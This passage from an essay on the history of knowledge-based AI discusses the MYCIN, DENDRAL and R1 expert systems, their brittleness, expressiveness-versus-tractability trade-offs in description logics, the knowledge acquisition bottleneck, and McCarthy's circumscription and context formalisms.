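Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all the prescriptions. They did not know who had written them, or that one of the prescribers was a computer program. This precaution mattered because Victor Yu had himself developed MYCIN's meningitis rules. Each prescriber received 80 ratings.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases where at least five of the eight judges accepted the treatment | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable organism |
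|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists | 42.5% to 62.5% (mean 55.5%) | 3 to 5 | 0 or 1 each |
| Junior specialist | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN received the most favourable ratings, but only two more out of 80 than the best faculty specialist. The study is good evidence that MYCIN was about as good as specialists at choosing antibiotics for meningitis, but poor evidence that it was better. Its score of 65% also looks worse than it was, because the judges disagreed among themselves. In one case, MYCIN and four of the judges prescribed penicillin, while the other four judges added a second drug and rated penicillin alone as unacceptable.

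The doctors who had treated the patients never missed a treatable organism either, but they did this by prescribing more broadly than MYCIN. They gave two or three drugs in eight of the cases, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough.

Yu and colleagues considered the small number of cases the study's main limitation. The task also covered only part of a doctor's work. Before MYCIN started, people had examined the patient, ordered tests and written the results in words it could use.

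### The Knowledge Principle

In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987), Lenat and Feigenbaum drew their Knowledge Principle from programs like MYCIN. It holds that a system's high competence comes mainly from its knowledge of its own domain, including concepts, methods and rules of thumb as well as facts. They thought only a small part of this knowledge could be made to apply across domains without losing most of its power.

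They proposed that a program's performance on a task depends on three thresholds:

- **The well-formedness threshold** is the least a program must know to state the problem at all. A program that cannot represent a bacterium cannot even ask which one is making the patient ill.
- **The competence threshold** is the level of an ordinary practitioner. On the way up to it, each new piece of knowledge improves performance by more than the last.
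- **The total expert threshold** is the point at which the program can handle almost all of the rare cases too. Between competence and this point, new knowledge still helps, but the program seldom needs it.

Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that many useful tasks are narrow enough for a program to reach competence with only 50 to 1,000 rules, and that about as many more would take it much of the way to total expertise. They cited no counts to support these figures, which seem to be based on experience. MYCIN, with about 500 rules, falls in the middle of the range.

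The two men also argued that intelligent behaviour does not require a sophisticated reasoning method that has yet to be discovered. MYCIN is some evidence for this. Its backward chaining is a simple procedure, and the Stanford researchers reused it, under the name EMYCIN, in other consultation programs.

### Forty-three million molecules

Lenat and Feigenbaum's most detailed evidence comes from DENDRAL, the Stanford program that works out the structure of molecules. A chemist may know that each molecule of a substance has 20 carbon atoms, 43 hydrogen atoms and one nitrogen atom (C₂₀H₄₃N), but there are millions of ways to connect these atoms. The table shows how many candidate structures remained as DENDRAL's builders added sources of knowledge. The last two columns are calculated from these counts, and a "halving" cuts the list of candidates in half.

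| Source of knowledge | Structures remaining | Reduction factor | Equivalent halvings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topology (the limits of three-dimensional space) | 42,867,912 | – | – |
| Valences (how many bonds each atom can form) | 14,715,814 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Rules of thumb for mass spectrometry | 1,284,792 | 11.5 | 3.5 |
| First principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) | 1 | 1,074,648 | 20.0 |

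The reduction factor is a better measure of a rule's contribution than the number of structures it eliminates, because a chemist with a million candidates is hardly closer to an answer than one with 43 million. The rules about valences eliminate the most structures, about 28 million. But getting from 43 million structures to one takes about 25 halvings, and the NMR rules provide 20 of them, almost four-fifths. The NMR rules are also highly specialised, since they are useful only for reading one kind of laboratory measurement. First principles, which apply throughout chemistry, remove only 16% of the candidates they are given.

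Lenat and Feigenbaum pointed out that the alternative to using chemists' knowledge was to make a blind search 43 million times faster. They thought this might take 43 million processors, whereas in 1965 people could already ask chemists how they solved such problems and write down their answers.

The table is less conclusive than it looks. The NMR rules were applied last, so the figures don't show how far they would have reduced the original list on their own. These rules also use a measurement of the substance, so some of the reduction is due to the new data, although DENDRAL could not have used that data without rules for interpreting it. And the table covers only one problem, though Lenat and Feigenbaum call it typical.

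### R1, an expert system in industry

The Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) let customers choose the components of their computers, so most of the systems it sold were one of a kind. Someone had to check each order for missing parts and work out how everything would fit together. DEC had tried several times to automate this task with conventional software and failed. McDermott (1980) described R1, later called XCON, a rule-based program that could do it. Given an order, R1 adds any missing parts and draws diagrams of the complete system, which typically has about 90 components.

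R1 works forwards from the order to the finished design. At each step, it compares its rules with the design so far and applies one whose conditions match, preferring more specific rules. In *The Formative Years* (1981), a history of the project, McDermott says he had expected to need rules for checking partial designs and correcting mistakes. But R1's rules were sufficient to make the correct choice the first time at each step. A typical order took about 1,000 steps, with an average of three possible paths at each, so a program that tried the combinations blindly would never have finished.

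The first version of R1 had about 250 rules and could handle simple orders. Over the next five months, McDermott asked DEC's experts what was wrong with R1's designs and added rules to fix the problems. By September 1979, R1 had about 750 rules. McDermott was surprised that the special cases needed twice as much knowledge as the basic task.

DEC then had six experts check R1's work on 50 recent orders. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, and only two were at a level of detail that DEC's human configurers normally handled. In regular use, R1 fell short of DEC's expectation that it would configure at least 90% of orders correctly. Between May and December 1980, staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. About a fifth of the reports were misunderstandings, and another fifth came from data entry errors. That leaves roughly a quarter of all orders with a fault in R1's own rules or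 component descriptions.

The program improved. According to *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, it had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95% to 98% accuracy, and was saving DEC an estimated $25 million a year. It also needed expensive rewriting to keep working.

R1's history fits Lenat and Feigenbaum's estimate of what it takes to reach competence, but it fits less well with their claim that doubling the number of rules takes a program much of the way to total expertise. R1 had three times as many rules as it started with and still made many mistakes. However, the number of rules is a crude measure of knowledge. When McDermott and three colleagues rewrote R1 in 1980, the new version could do slightly more than the old one with only about 500 rules.

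### What happens outside the domain

Expert systems were notoriously brittle, failing abruptly when a problem fell slightly outside what they were built for. Lenat and Feigenbaum compared the systems' performance to a plateau with a cliff at the edge. People's knowledge runs out too, but their plateau is much broader and the slope at its edge is gentler, because they have layers of more general knowledge to fall back on. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, used "brittle" slightly differently, to mean that the programs were hard to extend beyond their original scope and usually could not detect their own limits.

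McCarthy's main example is a patient with cholera. If a doctor tells MYCIN that the patient has cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommends two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die first from loss of fluids. McCarthy reports this as MYCIN's actual output, so it is an observed failure, although no patient was at risk. He adds that a physician would presumably know to treat the diarrhoea as well.

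A programmer could easily add a rule about replacing fluids in cholera, but MYCIN would still have no way to represent a patient getting worse while a treatment is working. Its ontology includes bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not illness or death. Its rules go directly from facts about the patient to a recommendation, and McCarthy points out that it makes no prediction about what the treatment will do. It therefore can't predict when a patient is likely to go home, or what might go wrong if a doctor prescribes penicillin. The doctors who supplied the rules had thought about such effects, but the program contains only their conclusions.

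MYCIN can check whether a word is in its vocabulary, but not whether a case is one that its rules were written to handle. Researchers came to understand the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease only after MYCIN was finished, and it responds to the name of a new bacterium with "unrecognized response". This is unhelpful but much safer than its advice about cholera, because the doctor can see that something is wrong.

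Lenat and Feigenbaum give the example of a program for diagnosing skin diseases that is asked about a ten-year-old car with reddish spots on its body. They say it "might decide" that the car has measles. This is an illustration, and they don't name any program that made the mistake. It is also unlikely to happen, because somebody would have to answer a series of medical questions about a car. But it shows that the program doesn't know that only living things get diseases. Everyone knows this, and nobody thinks to write it down for a program whose users are all expected to be asking about people.

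Their other example, also hypothetical, is more realistic. Suppose an expert system schedules jobs for the machines in a factory, and somebody accidentally drills a hole through the base plate of a milling machine. Even if they had never imagined such an accident, most people would realise that the machine can still handle large parts but that small ones might fall through the hole. They would work this out by thinking about the machine in more detail than usual. A typical expert system has only one level of detail built in. If it represents the machine only as available or unavailable, it can either keep sending every job to the machine or send none, and both are mistakes.

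R1 is a case where a program's knowledge was correct but did not suit what people wanted to do with it. About 20% of the orders that reached DEC's factories were incomplete, and R1 added the missing parts, as its designers intended. But the factories built as much of the computer as they could from the parts on the order while they asked the customer whether to add the missing ones, and R1's diagrams were useless for this. The solution was to have R1 configure each incomplete order a second time, leaving out the parts that could not work without the missing ones. The change took less than a month of one person's time, so R1 was not brittle in McCarthy's sense of being hard to extend, at least within its own domain.

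Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, note that simpler programs have built-in assumptions about how people will use the knowledge the programs contain. A payroll program, for example, contains a good deal of tax law, but a programmer would have to recode it before it could give tax advice. Systems with an explicit knowledge base are more flexible, but Bobrow and colleagues observe that those focused sharply on one task, like MYCIN, often contain no statement of where their knowledge stops applying.

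The evidence for brittleness consists mostly of a few observed cases, some invented ones, and an explanation of why such failures should be expected. None of it measures how quickly performance falls as problems move away from a system's domain. The explanation is still convincing, because anyone can inspect the rules and see what they leave out.

Brittleness also matters less when a competent person uses the system. McCarthy said that with MYCIN "the physician is supposed to supply the common sense", and he was unsure whether the program needed any of its own, but he argued that many other programs would be useless without common sense. As of 1984 MYCIN had not gone into regular use. Some specialists told him it could be used regularly if someone kept its medical knowledge up to date, and others thought it unsafe because it could not detect when a case was beyond its limits.

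### Why joining expert systems together does not help

One way to cover many domains is to connect hundreds of expert systems, each covering one domain. Feigenbaum's earlier "big switch" design, for example, passes each problem to the right specialist system. This could work for problems that belong entirely to one specialist. But operating the switch requires knowing what each specialist can and can't do, and the specialists often contain no record of this. Without that record, an infection program would look like the right choice for the patient with cholera.

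Many problems also need several specialists at once, but by 1987 Lenat and Feigenbaum had concluded that linking large expert systems does not produce a more general one. Rules within a single system combine well because they share a vocabulary and a set of assumptions, but these differ from one system to another. The builders of a scheduling program ask the factory's experts how they avoid reasoning about time and belief in general, then store only the few facts about each that the task requires. The builders of a medical program do the same for medicine and arrive at different simplifications, so each system becomes what Lenat and Feigenbaum called a "separate, simplified, knowledge universe".

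Suppose a factory connects MYCIN to its scheduling program to plan around a machine operator who has a blood infection. The scheduler needs an estimate of how many shifts the operator will miss. MYCIN records when a laboratory took a blood sample and distinguishes current samples from earlier ones, but it contains nothing about recovery. It represents the operator as a patient with associated samples, organisms and drugs, while the scheduler may represent him only as something a machine requires before it can run. Even if both programs store his name, neither can represent the fact that a sick person can't work.

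Numbers are no easier to share between programs. MYCIN's certainty factors often combine how likely something is with how dangerous it would be to ignore. In patients with burns, its rules give extra weight to *Pseudomonas*, a bacterium that is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics. This makes sense for choosing a drug, but a second program that treated the number as a probability would overestimate how common *Pseudomonas* is.

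A programmer could write a translation between any two systems, but with 100 systems there are 4,950 pairs. A common language would avoid this, but it would have to cover time, people, objects and causes in enough detail to express everything the systems need to exchange. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that this would require something close to the whole of common sense. They thought the knowledge only had to be consistent locally, since physicists had worked for decades with inconsistent wave and particle models of light. They supported these claims with reasoning about how people build expert systems and described no experiment in linking such systems.

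Expert systems can work together when they deal with the same things. In 1981 McDermott's group was developing two companions for R1, one to help salespeople choose components and one to schedule orders. The sales program would pass R1 an outline of the order along with any special requirements, and R1 would fill in the details. The plan was feasible because all three programs dealt with DEC's components and orders, and the same group was designing them to fit together.

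## Why research on knowledge representation stayed in narrow domains

In the 1980s most knowledge bases still covered a single subject, even though logic, which McCarthy had wanted to use for the Advice Taker, seemed to offer the common language that expert systems lacked. One account, given in *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence* (2018), is that early programs failed on cases their programmers had not anticipated, people blamed missing knowledge, and some programmers shrank the domain until they could write down everything relevant. This explains why small domains were attractive, but not why researchers found it so hard to widen them again.

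### Expressive languages and slow reasoning

*A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (Levesque and Brachman, 1985) gives the best-known technical reason. Drawing conclusions from a knowledge base in first-order logic, the standard logic of mathematics, means proving theorems, and no algorithm can decide for every sentence whether it is a theorem. Removing "all" and "some" from the logic makes such an algorithm possible, but computer scientists strongly believe that any such algorithm will be impractically slow in the worst cases.

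Much of the difficulty comes from statements that leave something open. In logic, someone can write that the umbrella is in the hall or in the car without saying which, whereas a simple database would need one location. A program that reasons from the open statement may have to consider both cases, and each additional either-or statement can double the number of cases. Brachman and Levesque (2005) point out in lecture slides that 30 such statements can produce 2³⁰ combinations, or about a billion.

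Levesque and Brachman wanted researchers to study languages less expressive than full logic, in which a program can always answer correctly and in reasonable time. They were thinking of a robot that must determine whether it is raining, and where its umbrella is, before it can act. Such a robot can't wait months for an answer, as a mathematician using a theorem prover on an open problem might. With full logic, the robot might usually get an answer quickly, but nobody could guarantee this because nobody could say what a usual question was.

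### How one construct makes an easy problem hard

A fast language and a slow one can differ very little. In *The Tractability of Subsumption in Frame-Based Description Languages*, Brachman and Levesque (1984) compared two simple languages for describing kinds of things. FL has the four constructs in this table, and FL⁻ has all of them except RESTR.

| Construct | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
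| AND | (AND person male) | a person who is male |
| ALL | (ALL child doctor) | something whose children are all doctors |
| SOME | (SOME child) | something with at least one child |
| RESTR | (RESTR child male) | a child who is male, in other words a son |

Researchers studied the problem of subsumption. One description subsumes another if their structure guarantees that everything fitting the second also fits the first. For example, "person with at least two children" subsumes "person with at least three male children", and a program can establish this without any information about families. Subsumption lets a program place a new concept among its existing ones and apply the information it already has about them. If someone asks for the area of a three-sided polygon, the program can classify it as a triangle and use the formula for triangles.

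Suppose a program using FL⁻ has to decide whether description A subsumes description B:

- A is (AND person (ALL child doctor)).
- B is (AND (AND person male) (ALL child rich) (ALL child doctor)).

The algorithm has three steps:

1. It removes the nested AND, so that B becomes (AND person male (ALL child rich) (ALL child doctor)).
2. It merges the conditions on the same relation. B is now (AND person male (ALL child (AND rich doctor))).
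3. It looks for a match in B for each part of A. "Person" is there. For (ALL child doctor), it runs the same check on what the descriptions require of the children, and finds that "doctor" subsumes "rich and a doctor". A therefore subsumes B.

The time this check takes grows at most with the square of the length of the descriptions, so doubling their length makes it take up to about four times as long.

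With RESTR, a program can no longer just match the parts one at a time. Suppose all of a person's friends who have children are happy, and all of the person's friends whose children are all doctors are happy. Then all of the person's friends are happy. The first condition covers the friends who have children, and the second covers those who don't, because a friend with no children has no child who isn't a doctor, so logically all of that friend's children are doctors. FL has no word for "or" or "not", yet a program can only reach this conclusion by splitting the friends into two cases. Longer descriptions can require many such splits at once.

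Brachman and Levesque proved that subsumption in FL probably has no fast algorithm. They showed how to turn any question about whether one statement built from "and", "or" and "not" implies another into a question about subsumption in FL. A fast method for subsumption would then give a fast method for implication, which computer scientists strongly believe is impossible. Brachman and Levesque called the sudden change in difficulty a "computational cliff".

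Making a description language more expressive doesn't always make reasoning intractable. Brachman and Levesque found that FL⁻ still had a fast algorithm after they added both counting ("at least two") and chains of relations ("child of a child"). The resulting language can describe a person with at least two grandchildren, which seems harder than describing a son. However, Nebel (1988) concluded that complete reasoning about definitions is intractable for any system with a non-trivial description language. His result also covered KANDOR, which people had conjectured to be both complete and fast.

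FL⁻ could describe any subject, as long as the descriptions were simple, so its limits favour narrow domains only indirectly. Someone building a program to schedule machines can check whether the facts about those machines ever require "or" and choose a language accordingly, while someone building a program for every subject can't rule out any kind of statement. A small knowledge base may also be quick to search, even in a language whose worst-case searches are very slow.

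### What restricted languages leave out

Doyle and Patil (1991), in *Two Theses of Knowledge Representation*, thought that restricting the language defeated the purpose of a general system. They drew on experience with NIKL, one of several systems with restricted languages for definitions. They gave the example of a legally employable person in the United States, who must be of employable age and either a citizen or a legal immigrant. NIKL could not express that definition because it had no "or". It also could not define an unemployed person, which requires "not", or a redhead, which requires naming a particular hair colour.

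A user who needed one of these concepts could enter it as an undefined term, but the program could not then determine where it belonged. The apparent alternatives could be worse. NIKL let a user declare that "happy" and "unhappy" exclude each other and together cover every emotional state, but its classification procedure ignored such declarations. It therefore could not distinguish "unhappy" from "emotional state" and merged the two.

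Doyle and Patil pointed out that users would respond by inventing their own mechanisms outside the shared language. These would differ between applications and could bring back the slow reasoning that the restrictions were meant to prevent. The trade-off encouraged narrow systems most directly in this way, because each group would be left to extend a general-purpose language for its own domain.

Doyle and Patil also objected to judging a language by its slowest case. They argued that any guaranteed response time will be too slow for some emergency, and that banning a construct is excessive when it may cause no trouble if people use it sparingly. They preferred a fully expressive language and a program that weighs the value of an inference against the resources it requires, even if it sometimes misses a valid conclusion. Levesque and Brachman had rejected incomplete reasoning because other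 programs would rely on the answers, and because the system might not interpret a definition as its user did.

Levesque and Brachman have a good case when the system is a component in safety-critical software, but Doyle and Patil have the better argument about general intelligence, because people manage without a guarantee of correct, complete and fast reasoning. Levesque and Brachman observed that people reading a geography book seem to have a limited ability to handle either-or statements, and have to switch into a puzzle-solving mode to reason about difficult ones. A program could do the same. The trade-off rules out a system that is fully expressive, always correct, complete and fast, but general intelligence may not require all four properties.

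Later practice drew on both sides. The Web Ontology Language (OWL) grew out of this research. One version, OWL DL, includes "or" and "not". Reasoning in OWL DL can take far longer than in FL in the worst case, but programs can reason with many real OWL ontologies quickly enough to be useful. Another version, OWL 2 EL, guarantees fast reasoning and suits large biomedical ontologies. It has no equivalent of ALL, so it can describe a disease located in the lung but not a person whose children are all doctors.

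### Deciding in advance what is relevant

Even with unlimited computing power, somebody would have to choose what to put in the knowledge base. In *From Here to Human-Level AI*, McCarthy distinguishes reasoning in a bounded informatic situation, where a person has decided in advance which phenomena to take into account, from reasoning in the common-sense informatic situation, where nobody has done so.

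McCarthy thought that almost all experimental work in AI took place in bounded situations, where the programmer decides what to include and has to revise the theory if something important is missing. Astronomers usually work this way too. They calculate a comet's orbit from Newton's law of gravity and leave out the push from gas escaping its surface. If the gas turns out to matter, a person has to notice this and write a new theory.

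His example of the other situation is an exam question about finding the height of a building with a barometer. The intended answer uses the difference in air pressure between the top and the bottom. But a student might propose dropping the barometer from the roof and timing its fall. A three-second fall would mean a height of about 44 metres. Other students might compare the barometer's shadow with the building's, lower it to the ground on a string and measure the string, or offer it to the janitor in exchange for the answer.

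A program that grades answers to the question of how to measure a building's height with a barometer needs some physics. It also needs everyday information, such as that things can fall from a roof, and that a janitor may know the building's height and want a barometer. Nobody could list in advance everything that might be relevant. A program that calculates heights from air pressure needs no information about roofs or janitors, because its designer has already excluded other methods.

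Choosing a narrow domain affects the concepts in a program as well as its facts. Wang (2006), in *Artificial Intelligence*, notes that many AI programs define concepts by strict conditions, although psychologists had long abandoned that view of human concepts. He argues that strict definitions work well in a simple domain that doesn't change. They fail when something happens that the designer didn't foresee, so designers who use them have a reason to keep the domain small.

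Setting boundaries can be reasonable, and McCarthy expected a general program to do it too, by assuming for the time being that only the apparently relevant facts matter. A student given the barometer problem in an exam, for example, should infer that the barometer is for measuring pressure. McCarthy wanted the program to draw the boundary itself and be able to move it, but he admitted that formalising relevance in a useful way "promises to be difficult". Bar-Hillel had raised much the same difficulty against the Advice Taker in the 1950s. This difficulty is more fundamental than the trade-off between expressiveness and speed, because a program with a faster theorem prover would still have to determine which facts to start from.

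### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

Builders of expert systems usually found that collecting the knowledge took more work than writing the program that used it, a problem researchers called the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Experts couldn't simply dictate the rules. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that most of the unwritten rules emerged when experts corrected the mistakes of an unfinished program, as had happened with the expert system R1.

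Building a system by interviewing an expert and correcting its mistakes suits a narrow domain. A specialist in infections can recognise a bad prescription immediately, and similar cases recur often enough for a correction to be useful again. Johnson and Zualkernan, in *Responses to "Generic tasks as building blocks for knowledge-based systems"*, describe the work as building a model of how the expert solves problems. Experts don't typically think in rules, so the interviewer needs such a model to decide what to record and what to ignore. Common sense isn't tied to a single task that would help the interviewer decide what to ignore, and although everyone is an expert in it, nobody can work through a representative set of cases.

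Even for a program in a single field, Mark Stefik and Peter Friedland spent two years learning molecular biology before they built MOLGEN. Broader knowledge would take far more work. Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that a knowledge base as broad as a person's would need about a million entries and two person-centuries of work, while competence in a narrow task would need at most 1,000 rules. Rules and entries are different units, but the gap is large enough to explain why most groups chose the narrow task.

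Programs that learn for themselves might have avoided the bottleneck, and Lenat had tried to build them. His program AM started with 100 simple mathematical concepts and a few hundred rules of thumb for exploring them. Its successor, Eurisko, ran for several thousand hours of computer time in half a dozen domains. Both produced surprising results but then stalled. Lenat and Feigenbaum blamed the small amount of knowledge the programs started with, arguing that a learner can understand new things only by relating them to what it already knows. Two programs by the same designer are weak evidence for a general law of learning, but they help explain why Lenat began writing knowledge down by hand.

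### Careers, tests and customers

A decade-long project to collect common sense didn't suit the way researchers worked. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that AI might be running out of important experiments that a student could start from scratch and finish in two years. As evidence, they cited the growing gap between when people graduated and when they won the Computers and Thought Award. They believed that a large shared knowledge base would make a new round of such experiments possible. Stefik had told them that much current research was stalled for lack of a knowledge base like this.

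Many researchers would have benefited from a general store of common-sense knowledge, but hardly anyone built one because each had little to gain from doing the work. A researcher whose program lacked common sense could add the few facts it needed for its examples and publish the result. The next researcher would then have to do this again. The economist Thomas Schelling described a similar problem with a mattress that has fallen onto a busy road. Traffic backs up for miles, and everyone in the queue would gain if somebody dragged the mattress away, but a driver who reaches it can steer round it and has nothing more to gain by stopping.

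Judging programs by measurable results also favoured specialised systems. Wang points out that once people fix a set of test problems, someone can design a program that does well on them and can do nothing else. This happened with chess. Some people had expected top-level play to require general intelligence, but the programs that achieved it relied largely on searching through moves and countermoves, and they could do nothing except play chess.

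Customers also favoured narrow systems, since the Digital Equipment Corporation wanted correct computer orders and did not need a program that understood everyday life. McCarthy complained that slow progress and the demand to exploit existing discoveries had led many to redefine AI in ways that left part of the task to people. *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence*, in American Scientist, quotes Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, complaining that AI had only "collections of dumb specialists in small domains".

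Nilsson (1995), in *Eye on the Prize*, described the same shift, from general-purpose programs to what he called performance programs, which were competent only in particular areas. He thought the field was about to turn back towards general, humanlike competence. In a later essay, quoted in *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), he argued for general-purpose "educable" systems that people could teach to do any of the thousands of jobs that humans do. Instead of supplying a scheduler's knowledge from the start, as a machine-scheduling program requires, the builder of an educable system would have to supply enough general knowledge for it to learn scheduling, and later perhaps bookkeeping, from a teacher.

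Most of the evidence about incentives is testimony from people who wanted more general research, and they may have underestimated how sensible their colleagues were. The incentives also did not stop everyone. By 1987 Lenat's Cyc project had started in Texas, and a Japanese project was building a large electronic dictionary of concepts. Incentives probably explain why so few groups tried, but they are not evidence of whether more attempts would have succeeded.

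### The case for narrow work

Bobrow and colleagues observed that expert systems often succeeded because of their narrow focus. A narrow claim is also easier to test. Eight specialists could judge MYCIN's prescriptions because they knew what a good prescription looked like, but no comparable panel could have assessed the Advice Taker. Wang thought mainstream AI was pursuing the wrong goal but accepted that its work on specific domains was sound and valuable.

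Lenat and Feigenbaum had a reservation about this defence because they held that an experiment teaches researchers about intelligence only if the program can do something its builder didn't expect. They classed most work on expert systems as useful engineering. By their standard, the trial of MYCIN was a good test of a medical tool but a weaker one of any theory of intelligence.

Some specialised work did produce something reusable. The computer scientist B. Chandrasekaran argued that rules described what expert systems do at too low a level. He proposed building the systems from generic tasks, kinds of problem solving that recur across subjects. His examples came from diagnosis and routine design. Each generic task would have its own strategy and way of organising knowledge, so developers could reuse a tool for diagnosing diseases to diagnose machines.

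Jean-Marc David, in one of the responses to Chandrasekaran, described a related design used in DIVA, an expert system he had worked on that diagnoses faults in large rotating machines from their vibrations. DIVA was divided into about 20 tasks and subtasks, though these were not the ones Chandrasekaran had proposed. David said this structure made it clear what knowledge was still missing and made the system easier to debug and maintain.

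Yumi Iwasaki, Richard Keller and Feigenbaum supported the idea of reusable tools but thought it missed the larger problem. A carmaker that built one knowledge base for designing cars and another for diagnosing faults would enter largely the same facts twice, in two incompatible forms. They preferred a single knowledge base from which people could derive versions for particular tasks. Basic thermodynamics, for instance, applies to refrigerators, air conditioning and power stations. They conceded that it might be impossible to write knowledge down without assuming something about how it would be used.

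Generic tasks, such as diagnosis, make methods general but leave the facts specialised. A strategy for diagnosis is more informative than a single all-purpose procedure like means-ends analysis, because it reflects what diagnoses have in common. But a tool built to diagnose patients would still need knowledge of turbines before it could diagnose their faults.

Narrow programs could still be useful parts of a general one. Nilsson expected future general programs to use performance programs as tools, much as people do. Wang favoured a similar design, with a general-purpose core that chooses a tool, monitors it and steps in when no tool fits. He compared the core to a pair of hands, which a bundle of tools can't replace even though someone can make a better tool for any particular job. He doubted that researchers could obtain the core by collecting enough special solutions, because such solutions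 mix general principles with domain-specific tricks, and the two are very hard to separate.

### Knowledge graphs

Some of the field's descendants are narrower than others. Medical ontologies still cover a single subject, and their builders still decide in advance which kinds of things and relations to include. Knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between things, can be far broader. Wikidata, a public knowledge graph that volunteers edit, has entries for more than 100 million items, from villages to proteins.

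Knowledge graphs achieve this breadth mainly by keeping each statement simple. A typical statement links Paris to France by the relation "capital of". In Levesque and Brachman's terms, such a graph is close to a database, which is fast to search but poor at representing what is unknown or only usually true. Like encyclopedias, knowledge graphs also tend to omit facts that writers have little reason to mention, such as that a cup of tea will spill if turned upside down.

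## What a general knowledge system has to be able to do

A knowledge graph can record that a jar contains bacteria, but working out why canning is safe takes more than such links. In his lecture on generality, McCarthy defined a sterile container as a sealed one in which all the bacteria are dead. Heat kills bacteria, so a person who seals a jar and heats it can conclude that it is sterile without knowing which bacteria were inside or how many. An expert system that applies its rules only to things it can name would need a list of the bacteria and have to deal with them one by one.

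Ordinary logic can express "all the bacteria", but McCarthy thought finding a language for general common-sense knowledge was still the key problem of generality. The main difficulties arise when nobody has decided in advance which facts the program should consider.

### Rules with exceptions

Birds fly, but penguins don't, and neither do dead birds or birds with their feet set in concrete. A programmer can write some of these exceptions into the rule, but someone can always think of another. Marvin Minsky used the example in 1982 to cast doubt on mathematical logic as a language for common sense, and McCarthy responded in *A Bird Can Fly* (1982).

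Ordinary logic is monotonic, which means adding a premise never removes a conclusion. A program that concludes from "all birds fly" that Tweety flies will still hold that conclusion after learning that Tweety is a penguin. A general program needs default reasoning, in which it draws the conclusion that normally holds and withdraws it if it learns of an exception. McCarthy's method for this is circumscription. The rules below simplify a set from McCarthy's *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge* (1985), where "ab" means "abnormal".

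| Rule | Meaning |
|---|---|
| bird(x) ∧ ¬ab₁(x) → flies(x) | A bird flies unless it is abnormal as regards flying. |
| penguin(x) → bird(x) ∧ ab₁(x) | A penguin is a bird that is abnormal as regards flying. |
| penguin(x) ∧ ¬ab₂(x) → ¬flies(x) | A penguin doesn't fly unless it is an abnormal penguin. |
| bird(x) ∧ ¬ab₃(x) → feathered(x) | A bird has feathers unless it is abnormal as regards feathers. |

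Suppose the program is given only the fact that Tweety is a bird. The rules alone don't settle whether Tweety flies, because Tweety might be abnormal. Circumscription adds the assumption that nothing is abnormal unless the facts require it. The program therefore concludes that Tweety flies and has feathers. It also assumes that Tweety isn't a penguin, because every penguin is abnormal as regards flying. If it is then given the fact that Tweety is a penguin, it withdraws the conclusion that Tweety flies and infers from the rule about penguins that Tweety doesn't. It still concludes that Tweety has feathers, because abnormality in one respect doesn't imply abnormality in others.

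In symbols, let A(ab, V) be everything the program knows, where V stands for the properties it is trying to work out, here flying, having feathers and being a penguin. Circumscription replaces A(ab, V) with

A(ab, V) ∧ ¬∃ab′, V′ [A(ab′, V′) ∧ ab′ ⊂ ab].

The added part rules out any state of affairs in which the program could drop some abnormalities without adding new ones and still satisfy all its stored knowledge.

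Somebody has to choose what goes into V, and the choice can have odd results. If V leaves out being a penguin, the program can infer only that Tweety flies unless it is a penguin. If V includes it, a program with no particular penguin in its knowledge base will infer that there are no penguins. With McCarthy's full set of rules, if V also includes being a bird, the program can infer that there are no birds. He proposed listing these choices, which depend on a person's judgement about birds, in a statement of policy separate from the knowledge base. He called this idea "admittedly somewhat unsatisfactory".

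A default rule can be a convention rather than a statistical claim. McCarthy imagines someone who orders a bird cage and receives one without a top. The customer can refuse to pay, although he never mentioned that his bird could fly. If the bird is a penguin and the builder wastes money on a top, the customer should have said so. This convention would work even if most caged birds were penguins. McCarthy did not object to using probabilities where people have the numbers, and he acknowledged that circumscription does not weigh evidence, so it would be a poor replacement for MYCIN's certainty factors.

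### Facts that hold only in a context

The rule about birds also assumes that there is air to fly in. McCarthy thought a critic with a little ingenuity could usually find a wider context in which a statement fails. Even with "the book is on the table", a critic could ask what may lie between the two, or whether anything is "on" anything else in a spacecraft. He concluded that there is no most general context. Statements that included every assumption would also be too long to use.

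His proposal was to treat contexts as things that a program can reason about. In *Notes on Formalizing Context*, McCarthy adopted a notation from R. V. Guha, who had built contexts into Lenat's Cyc. The formula ist(c, p) means that statement p is true in context c. For example:

- ist(Sherlock Holmes stories, "Holmes is a detective")
- ist(US legal history, "Holmes is a Supreme Court Justice")

These don't conflict, and the program can keep facts about the two men apart. In the legal context, the maiden name of Holmes's mother is Jackson, while in the stories she has none.

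A lifting rule carries a fact from one context to another, changing its form where necessary. Suppose someone has written a small theory of stacking, which includes the rule that if x is on y, then x is above y. The theory doesn't mention time. A robot that moves blocks around does need to keep track of time, so its main context contains statements such as on(A, B, S₀), meaning that block A is on block B in situation S₀. The robot can still use the theory:

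1. One lifting rule states that on(x, y, s) is true in the main context exactly when on(x, y) is true in the context of situation s. The robot can therefore infer on(A, B) in the context of S₀.
2. Another lifting rule states that the whole theory of stacking is true in the context of every situation. Within the context of S₀, the robot can now infer above(A, B).
3. A lifting rule for "above", of the same form as the one for "on", takes the result back to the main context as above(A, B, S₀).

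People can therefore write the theory once, in its simplest form, and use it in programs that represent time differently. Lifting rules might also help with the incompatible simplifications that Lenat and Feigenbaum found in expert systems. McCarthy's example is a jet engine that has one price in an Air Force database and another in General Electric's, because the two prices are based on different assumptions about spare parts. But whoever writes the rule would have to know those assumptions, and builders often don't record them.

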